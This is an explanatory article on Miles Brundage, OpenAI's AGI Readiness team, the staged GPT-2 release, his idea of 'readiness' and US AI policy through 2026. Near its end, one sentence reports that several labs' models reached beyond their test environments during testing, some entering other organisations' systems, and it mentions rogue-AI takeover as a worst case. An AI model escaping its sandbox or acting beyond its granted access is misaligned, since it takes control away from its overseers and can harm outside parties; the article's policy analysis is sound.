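# Miles Brundage, "AGI readiness" and OpenAI's AGI Readiness team

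## What was OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and why did it end?

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2018 to October 2024. In his last job there, he led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world around it could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

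On 23 October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving and that the team was disbanding. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI systems of its time) was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. Several news reports presented his exit as another sign that OpenAI was losing interest in safety, but Brundage described it much more mildly. He has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier labs.

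### Brundage's work at OpenAI

Before joining OpenAI, Brundage earned a doctorate in the social study of science and technology from Arizona State University, held a research post at Oxford and spent some time at the US Department of Energy. According to his farewell essay, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he started at the company as a research scientist on the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. Neither he nor the reporters who covered his exit said when the last job or the team began. The team existed in 2024, since a former member, Rosie Campbell, later told a court that she belonged to it that year.

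Brundage credits the teams he led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and driving its first several system cards. In external red teaming, people from outside the company try to make a model misbehave so that the developer learns of flaws before the public does. OpenAI has used external testers for its frontier models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

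Both practices continued after he left OpenAI. *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company's statement of principles from early 2025, lists external red teaming among its safety tests and refers readers to the system cards for four of its models. The credit for starting both practices is Brundage's own claim, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on the essay containing it before publication.

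His teams also published research on how language models affect society, on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and on the regulation of frontier AI. Another subject was compute governance, the use of control over computing hardware to carry out AI policy. The case for it is that, unlike software, data and talent, chips can be found and counted by inspectors and denied to buyers by governments, and very few firms make the advanced ones.

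### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-documented piece of this work is the 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The company announced it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications*, a post Brundage wrote with six co-authors.

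OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what it should publish. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

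In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security research. Brundage is the first author listed on OpenAI's update about the release, which introduced the term "staged release" for publishing a family of models gradually and taking time at each stage to study the effects. In August OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters, along with its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The full model came out on 5 November (Synced, 2019), almost nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the whole process, explains that the gaps between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

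The gaps yielded some findings. Researchers at Cornell asked people to judge news articles, and 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Software for detecting GPT-2's output reached an accuracy in the low to mid-90% range, while OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need at least 99.9%. More than five groups told the company that they had replicated the model. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

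Critics, many of them academics, had called the fears overblown from the start, and some suspected a publicity stunt, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The quiet outcome favours the critics on GPT-2 itself. It is harder to say whether the caution was a mistake, because nobody knows what an immediate full release would have led to, and OpenAI acted partly to set an example for the release of later models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records a field that remained divided, with continuing support for staged release. It also shows that leaks can undermine the approach. When Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, someone leaked the model 12 days after the company had opened hosted access to it.

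### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI returned to the episode in its 2025 statement of principles. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. It said that anyone who expects such a jump can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as the example. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it favours iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and improving the safeguards for the next.

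Brundage objected on X in March 2025. He praised most of the statement but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He said the release was an early case of iterative deployment, since OpenAI put the model out in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution depended on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He was more troubled by the burden of proof he saw in the passage, which seemed to him to make every concern alarmist until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Nolan asked OpenAI for comment and got no answer.

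The 2019 documents support Brundage on motive. In its February post, OpenAI gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model and did not mention AGI, though people inside the company may have had reasons they did not publish. Brundage is only partly right about method, because the release ended up being incremental but OpenAI had not announced it that way. In February the company promised to discuss its strategy again in six months and set no timetable for the larger versions, and MIT Technology Review described staged release as a change of stance that the company made in May.

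OpenAI has since softened the passage slightly. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version with "disproportionate" where the text now has "outsized", and "didn't release" where it now has "initially didn't release". The added "initially" partly supports Brundage's point, though OpenAI didn't explain the change. Zvi also defended the original decision for reasons close to Brundage's. He argued that the fears look silly only in hindsight, and that a gradual release let OpenAI find out whether they were justified while it could still stop.

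### What the AGI Readiness team did

Much of the AGI Readiness team's work was internal, because Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board. He wrote that in this role he had begun to think more explicitly about OpenAI's ability to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's ability to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. The team was also working out a scale of "levels of AI", because Brundage thought the term AGI implied too sharp a line between having it and not having it. He hoped to publish a paper on the subject with OpenAI.

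Until shortly before the announcement, the team included an Economic Research sub-team led by Pamela Mishkin. Campbell had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked closely with Brundage. Her work there covered tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences). In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She told the jury that the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The team was especially worried about concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of what AI can do. The court later dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

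Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the team achieved, because private advice leaves little public record and Brundage listed the accomplishments of Policy Research and AGI Readiness without separating them.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said he could not easily rank them. One was that he lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent, and its output examined from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. Another was that he found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working in it every day, and he thought the public was right to question policy ideas from people with a financial stake. He also felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI lacked, and he expected to do more for the world's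 readiness from outside.

Brundage thought some industry constraints on publishing were reasonable. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing policy but had not always agreed with how the company applied it, and he wrote that for him the constraints had "become too much". Some coverage made his complaint sound stronger. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported him as saying that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research. In his essay, Brundage attributed the difficulty to OpenAI's high profile and did not accuse the company of tightening its rules to restrain him.

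An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to resign and expected to learn from his independent work, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. The company also offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not ask to review his publications in return. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to do so.

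### Where the staff and projects went

The Economic Research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI moved the rest of the team to other teams, which Brundage did not name. He was arranging to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a team his colleague Joshua Achiam was building, but he did not say which projects.

Campbell testified that members of the dissolved team could look for other jobs inside OpenAI. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. The Mendocino Voice reports that she learned of the dissolution at the end of 2024, and heard at the same time that OpenAI would disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This conflicts with reports from 2024 that OpenAI broke up Superalignment in May and that Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness in October.

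Mission Alignment, the one team that Brundage named as inheriting his projects, also closed, after less than a year and a half. Altman had announced it on 25 September 2024, a month before Brundage's farewell, to promote OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news that the company had dissolved the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, confirms that this happened in February 2026. By August Achiam had left the company too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

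### Was the dissolution a retreat from safety?

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving, but neither his essay nor OpenAI's statement explains why the company broke up the team instead of appointing a new head. Neither says who made that decision, or whether it came before or after Brundage decided to leave. Any account of the motive is therefore an inference.

Critics inferred that OpenAI was continuing to retreat from safety, and recent events gave them good reason to suspect it. The company had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years, then disbanded the team within a year of announcing it. Nolan writes that half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* it never received that computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander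 Madry from the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that by August nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. In October, the month of Brundage's announcement, OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round while it considered becoming a for-profit business.

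Brundage's own account suggests otherwise. He advised most people who got the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction, and expected investment in safety to keep growing. He wrote this while still an employee, and his chief executive was among those who read his drafts, so the positive tone is limited evidence. Some critics argued that he had reason to be polite whatever he thought, because a bitter farewell would scare off the safety-minded people OpenAI needed. They also suspected that he had stopped giving advice because nobody was listening. That is possible, but by this reasoning friendly and hostile farewells would both count as proof of a retreat, and Brundage did write in the same essay that OpenAI was not ready for AGI.

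Meyer offered a more ordinary explanation, presented as a guess. OpenAI had been hiring senior policy people, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, and Brundage's responsibilities had shrunk as they arrived. Losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage's essay offers some support for this, since it says Economic Research had been part of his team "until recently", which suggests he lost it before he announced his departure. But his remaining job was still broad, covering the whole world's readiness and giving him access to the board, and he did not complain of losing responsibilities.

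Later events have extended the pattern the critics described. When Madry's successor at Preparedness also stepped down, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agree that responsibility is now divided by subject among senior staff in existing teams. These events don't establish what OpenAI's managers intended in October 2024, but they show that the company has repeatedly chosen to distribute such work.

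Whether that weakens the work depends on the kind of work. A specialist on biological risk can probably do the same job in another department. AGI Readiness existed in large part to give executives and the board an overall judgement of what the company lacked, and that is easily lost when the team is split up. Campbell's case is the most direct evidence that something was lost. She was one employee, and she testified for the side suing OpenAI, but she had told colleagues much the same when she left, long before the trial, saying she could not see a place at the company where she could continue this kind of work.

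## What did Brundage mean by being ready for AGI?

In a side note to his farewell essay, Brundage described "ready for AGI" as rough shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He gave no test for whether a company or government was ready.

The definition applies three standards to three activities. Brundage didn't define the standards, but the rest of the essay gives a rough idea of them. Safety covers catastrophic risks as well as everyday failures such as biased or invented answers. Security, in the field's usual sense, means protecting models from theft and tampering. The benefit standard is the most demanding. Brundage thought AI would not automatically benefit everyone, just as electricity and modern medicine had not, and he expected a growing gap between what free and paying users get. A lab could therefore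 build a safe, secure model and still not meet the benefit standard because few people could afford it.

Companies do most of the work of developing and deploying AI, and governments do most of the governing, though companies also govern themselves. Brundage noted that regulation leaves many decisions in frontier AI to the people who work in the field.

The "increasingly capable AI systems" in question keep changing, so safeguards that are good enough for this year's models may fail with next year's. Being ready in this sense therefore means being able to keep up, and a company or country can lose that ability.

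### Why he distrusted a single threshold

Other writers have since made a more detailed case for Brundage's view that AGI is not a yes-or-no matter. AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it may meet one definition of AGI long before another. Helen Toner, a researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, points out that if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the competing definitions at about the same time. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade away.

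The essay *AGI is not a milestone* raises a different problem, which is that people could only identify an AI system as AGI in retrospect. The builders of the atomic bomb could tell from the explosion that they had succeeded, but whether an AI system transforms the world depends on what happens after its release. If the essay is right, a government that waits for AGI before it prepares will start too late.

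A scale with several levels, such as the "levels of AI" that Brundage's team was working out, avoids some of these difficulties. His essay does not list the levels. He probably meant the five-step scale that OpenAI had shown its staff in July 2024. As reported in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), the steps are:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do.
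3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

Fortune (2024) asked where AGI belonged on this scale and whether there might be a sixth level. Google DeepMind had published a different scale in 2023. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle, with levels from "emerging" to "superhuman". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes this as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that DeepMind ties its levels to percentiles of human performance without fully specifying how, and that no fixed procedure governs revisions, which leaves much to the discretion of the lab that wrote the scale.

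OpenAI posted in July 2024 that its levels were a work in progress and that it would "share more soon", according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). The paper Brundage hoped to publish with the company does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. The lack of a published scale weakens his concept, because he could have used one to say which level of AI a company was ready for and which it was not. "Not ready" on its own is the kind of yes-or-no verdict he distrusted.

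### Whose readiness, and by when

In his last job Brundage assessed both OpenAI's readiness ("organizational readiness") and the world's ("societal readiness"). The two affect each other, because regulation shapes what companies do, but one can exist without the other. For example, a careful company may release a well-tested model in a country that has no plan for the workers the model displaces, or strict regulators may restrain a careless company.

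He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready at the relevant time. This helps explain why Brundage thought his verdict would be uncontroversial among OpenAI's leaders. A company can admit that it lacks safeguards for systems nobody has built yet and still expect to have the safeguards in time.

Whether OpenAI and the world were on track is the harder question, and Brundage gave no yes-or-no answer. He did say that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. The answer, he wrote, would depend on these factors, among others:

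- how the culture of safety and security develops over time;
- how regulation changes companies' incentives;
- how AI capabilities develop and how difficult safety turns out to be.

Managers can improve a company's culture and legislators can change its incentives, but nobody can decide how difficult safety will be. A well-run and well-regulated company could therefore still not be on track to be ready for AGI, and inspecting it would not be enough to find out.

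### The 2023 scorecard

Brundage came closest to measuring readiness in May 2023, 17 months before he left OpenAI. In *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (Brundage, 2023), he graded the world's progress in six areas, speaking only for himself. His team had not yet publicly used the word "readiness" for its work, and he did not present the grades as a measure of readiness. Reading them that way is an interpretation, though the areas closely match his later definition.

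| Area | Grade | What he thought it required | Why he gave this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | B- | Agreement on how much everyone could gain or lose from AI, so that rivals have reason to cooperate | The public saw significant risks and supported regulation. Policymakers were talking about AI a lot, and there were some signs of concern about a race between developers. |
| Technical tooling | C- | Fast progress in safety and policy research, so that the tools for managing risks exist in time | Too few people worked on this, and much of the investment seemed inefficient, such as safety start-ups with unclear plans. |
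| Regulatory infrastructure | C+ | Reporting and licensing rules, outside audits, incident reports, liability insurance and compute governance | Policymakers had begun to pay serious attention only in the past few months. It was unclear whether the EU's AI Act and White House interest would bring results fast enough. |
| Public say in decisions | D+ | New ways for the public to influence companies' decisions, more involvement by democratic governments, and more openness | There had been little effort so far, though OpenAI was investing in it. |
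| Societal resilience | F | Ways to prove that people and media are genuine, wider knowledge of AI, and stronger social safety nets | Deepfakes and voice scams were already spreading, and few people appreciated how piecemeal the technical fixes were. Policymakers underestimated the coming political fight over jobs. |
| Differential technological development (favouring protective uses of AI over harmful ones) | D+ | Heavy investment in defences such as better cybersecurity while people still have the advantage over hostile users and misaligned AI | Markets produced nearly all the good uses of AI, many applications had doubtful value, and nobody had made a major push to change the balance. |

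Each grade is Brundage's guess at how people would later judge the progress made by the time AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived. He imagined it arriving sometime this decade, averaging over the possible dates, and assumed that current trends would continue. He warned that even an A- would not mean "we're ready today". In his later terms, the scorecard measures whether the world is on track, so the C+ for regulation does not mean that the rules of 2023 were fairly good.

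The grades are a rough measure. Brundage gave no data or cut-off points for them, and admitted he had no airtight argument that success in all these areas would be enough. He also defined success more strictly in some areas than in others. For the public's say in decisions, success meant something like equal influence for every person, which authoritarian governments alone might make unattainable. That makes its D+ hard to compare with the D+ for protective technology.

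Brundage was more optimistic than the average of his grades suggests. He wrote that his overall optimism was closer to the B-, because he expected a shared understanding of the stakes to lead to progress elsewhere. He mostly left that expectation out of the other grades to keep them independent.

The scorecard also covers society much more than companies. Technical tools and outside audits bear on what happens inside a lab, but no grade covers a lab's management or safety culture, the factor Brundage listed first in 2024. He deliberately said little about particular AI capabilities. He expected the structural problems to stay much the same as AI improved, with a few leading labs holding most of the computing power and their capabilities steadily spreading to others.

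### How readiness differs from similar ideas

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much narrower in scope than AGI readiness. It is the company's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Its second version, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could create a new kind of severe threat, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

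OpenAI applied the policy in September 2026, when it said that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Applying the policy well is part of organizational readiness, but OpenAI could follow it perfectly for every model without learning whether the benefits reach most people or whether governments can cope.

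Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, has an AGI Readiness Policy, but it has more in common with the Preparedness Framework than with Brundage's idea. The policy describes levels of dangerous capability that would require strong protections, in areas such as cyberattacks and AI systems that copy themselves without human help. METR lists it among twelve company safety policies.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is one part of readiness. On the scorecard, Brundage put it under technical tooling, alongside work such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. A breakthrough in alignment would make safe development much easier, but it would not stop criminals from using aligned AI for voice scams, nor would it support people who lose their jobs.

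### A test case: weaknesses in cryptography

A discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 makes the definition more concrete. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Applying Brundage's definition to this case is an interpretation, not based on anything he has said about it.

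Much of what the companies did is evidence of their organizational readiness. They looked for dangerous abilities before releasing the models, told the US government what they had found, and consulted it about what to disclose. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. According to Hale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries responsibly. Anthropic had been more open when the risks were lower. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on a new signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

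OpenAI and Anthropic had both expected to spend several more years moving their own systems to newer cryptography, and are now rushing to finish in the first half of 2027. They are still adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks, which suggests that the existing ones were not enough. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing". With so few details available, people online speculated that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies had to be somewhat vague to keep the methods secret, but they also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

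Society has a remedy, post-quantum cryptography, but has not finished adopting it. These methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and the new standards rest on different mathematics from the algorithms with the newly found weaknesses. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that most of its human traffic already used post-quantum encryption by October 2025, but that a "long road" remained.

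The US standards agency, NIST, published its final plan for the change in October 2026, in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). NIST will disallow the old public-key methods only after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

The discovery has led some organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to move faster. Eight technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but did not commit to a shared deadline. Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. In Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, a security executive says that operators of critical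 infrastructure and other organisations short of money or staff will find it hardest to keep up.

By Brundage's definition, society is not ready for AI that can find such weaknesses, because many organisations still depend on the older cryptography. It is on track to be ready only if they can replace it before someone hostile makes the same discovery. Nobody knows how long that will take, and the two companies pointed out that labs outside the US are also doing research.

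This was also a fairly easy test, because engineers had already spent years preparing replacements to counter the threat from quantum computers. Even those may not last. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Otto concludes that readiness should be measured by how easily an organisation can replace its cryptography, whichever algorithm it uses now.

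## Why did he say that no one was ready, and has that held up?

In October 2024, Brundage said that no frontier lab was ready for AGI and that the world was not ready either. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this, and in 2026 the company came close to agreeing in public. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks, and asked Congress for mandatory rules.

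Brundage's claim that no one was ready has held up well for governments. It is harder to judge for companies, because their safeguards have improved but their models have also become more capable.

Brundage told OpenAI's executives and board what gaps he saw, but his farewell essay does not list them. His public writing suggests an argument with three premises, though he never set it out in this form:

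1. Very capable AI will arrive within years.
2. Handling it takes security, safety culture, regulation and government expertise that do not yet exist.
3. Commercial incentives will not lead companies to supply these things.

The missing safeguards are enough to show that nobody was ready in 2024. The short timetable makes the problem urgent, and the weak incentives make it unlikely to fix itself.

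### Very capable AI within a few years

Brundage published *Time's Up for AI Policy* in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. In it, he wrote that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years".

Developers first train a language model to imitate text from the internet, then give it feedback on how well it does real tasks. Brundage argued that with enough trial and error, this process could make a model better than humans at any well-defined task. He expected developers to scale it up, combine it with agents that operate computers, build bigger data centres and automate more of AI research itself. None of this required a scientific breakthrough, and he thought only a war over AI or a catastrophe that provoked a government crackdown would get in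 the way. He also admitted that he had no airtight argument, which is in some tension with "almost certain".

A few years earlier, Brundage had told effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) that forecasting when AI would arrive might not be the best use of their time, because many of the right policies were the same whatever the date. By October 2024 he had changed his mind, because he thought most policymakers would not act unless a problem looked urgent. He cited the many warnings about pandemics before COVID as an example. He still believed that many policies make sense on any timetable, so if AI arrives a few years later than he predicted, that would weaken his deadlines more than his recommendations.

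The forecast has no exact end date, but after two years it has held up well so far in mathematics and coding, the fields he singled out. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the past year's progress in both fields striking and note that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Lehane writes that AI agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic has said Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, up from low single digits a year earlier.

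The evidence does not meet the much higher standard of "nearly every cognitive domain". Lehane said in September 2026 that AI speeds up parts of the research behind new models but does not yet run that research without people. The success in mathematics and coding fits Brundage's reasoning better than his conclusion, because trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for a proof or a program. Work that depends on judgement often has no such check. The weak step in his argument was extending it from well-defined tasks to nearly all thinking, though "the next few years" are not over.

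### The suspicion of hype

Some people suspected that warnings like this served the industry. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts how David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, described a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to capture regulation. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, had a milder complaint. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes him as saying that he had worked on these subjects since 2017 and had always been surrounded by people who said AGI was two years away.

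Brundage's reply in December 2024 was partly an appeal to trust ("please, please trust me"), which will not persuade anyone who doubts the industry's honesty. His better argument was that the evidence was already public and that no secret insight explained why people at the labs were so confident. He also hoped that leaving the industry would make such claims harder to dismiss.

Events have weakened the charge of hype. The Trump administration effectively ended federal safety-testing requirements in January 2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that the same administration was discussing government review of new models before release. These officials had mocked the idea when the Biden administration pursued it, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

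But Brundage's claim that the evidence is all public has not held up well, and outsiders now have to take more on trust than they did when he wrote. In 2024 he saw no large gap between what labs had and what the public could use. Anthropic first offered Mythos to only about 50 companies, and unreleased models found the weaknesses in internet cryptography announced in December 2026.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

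Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI methods may improve quickly but reject the urgency. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates several stages that forecasts tend to treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work to benefit from them. Each stage can only go so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades.

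Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their way of working. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

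If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the world could be unready today and still have plenty of time to prepare. They support regulating dangerous uses as they appear and making society more resilient. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

*Time's Up for AI Policy* contains a partial answer, though Brundage wrote it before their essay appeared. He agreed that society had barely absorbed the models it already had, and took this as a sign of how much disruption was still to come. His worst cases, which include an AI-enabled biological weapon and a takeover by rogue AI, also depend little on how fast ordinary businesses adopt AI. A small group could build such a weapon even if most businesses had barely changed how they work.

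Two years is too short to test a prediction about decades of economic change, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to warn that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the skills lawyers use in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on catastrophic risk, because they expect AI's dangers to come mainly from deployment, and some incidents have not depended on anyone adopting a product. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached beyond the test environment during testing, in some cases entering other organisations' systems.

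### What he wanted by the end of 2025

*Time's Up for AI Policy* gives four things the world needed by the end of 2025, "if not earlier":

- comprehensive AI regulation in the US;
- far more government capacity, such as more AI engineers and scientists with security clearances;
- far better safety culture and processes at companies;
- significant progress in international talks on rules for military AI.

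He had also recently concluded that security should come first. He argued that no one can govern the technology if a lab cannot stop others from stealing or leaking a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The list partly answers the objection that nobody can test "not ready" without a stated standard. It sets requirements and a deadline, and Brundage later checked whether some of the requirements had been met. He never said how much regulation would be comprehensive or how many cleared engineers would be enough, so the objection still has some force. The vagueness hardly mattered at the deadline, because the US was far from meeting any reasonable version of the first two requirements.

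In early 2026, Brundage wrote in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the US was "running well behind" on regulation. He lowered his goal to removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that would have been possible if AI had progressed more slowly and work had started earlier, and he wasn't sure even that was achievable.

### Regulation

At the end of 2025, the US had no comprehensive federal AI law. The main state laws on frontier AI were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Brundage thought industry lobbying had weakened both. SB 53 required companies to publish a safety policy, but the policy didn't have to be good, and nobody outside the company had to check that the company followed it. The European Union had its AI Act, but he worried that American political pressure would weaken enforcement.

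Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the modest laws of 2025, arguing that detailed rules written ahead of time would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. He preferred first requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, then using that evidence to write better laws. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 in a similar way, and add that it gives government bodies power to verify what companies say.

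This is a good reason not to have set detailed technical standards in 2025, but it is a weaker answer to Brundage's complaint about checking. Legislators can require someone to confirm that a company is following its own policy without knowing which risks will matter most. Illinois did this in July 2026, when it became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, as Bailey notes.

Congress has moved more slowly. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. By early December there were three serious bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release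 of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government testers inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of them is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

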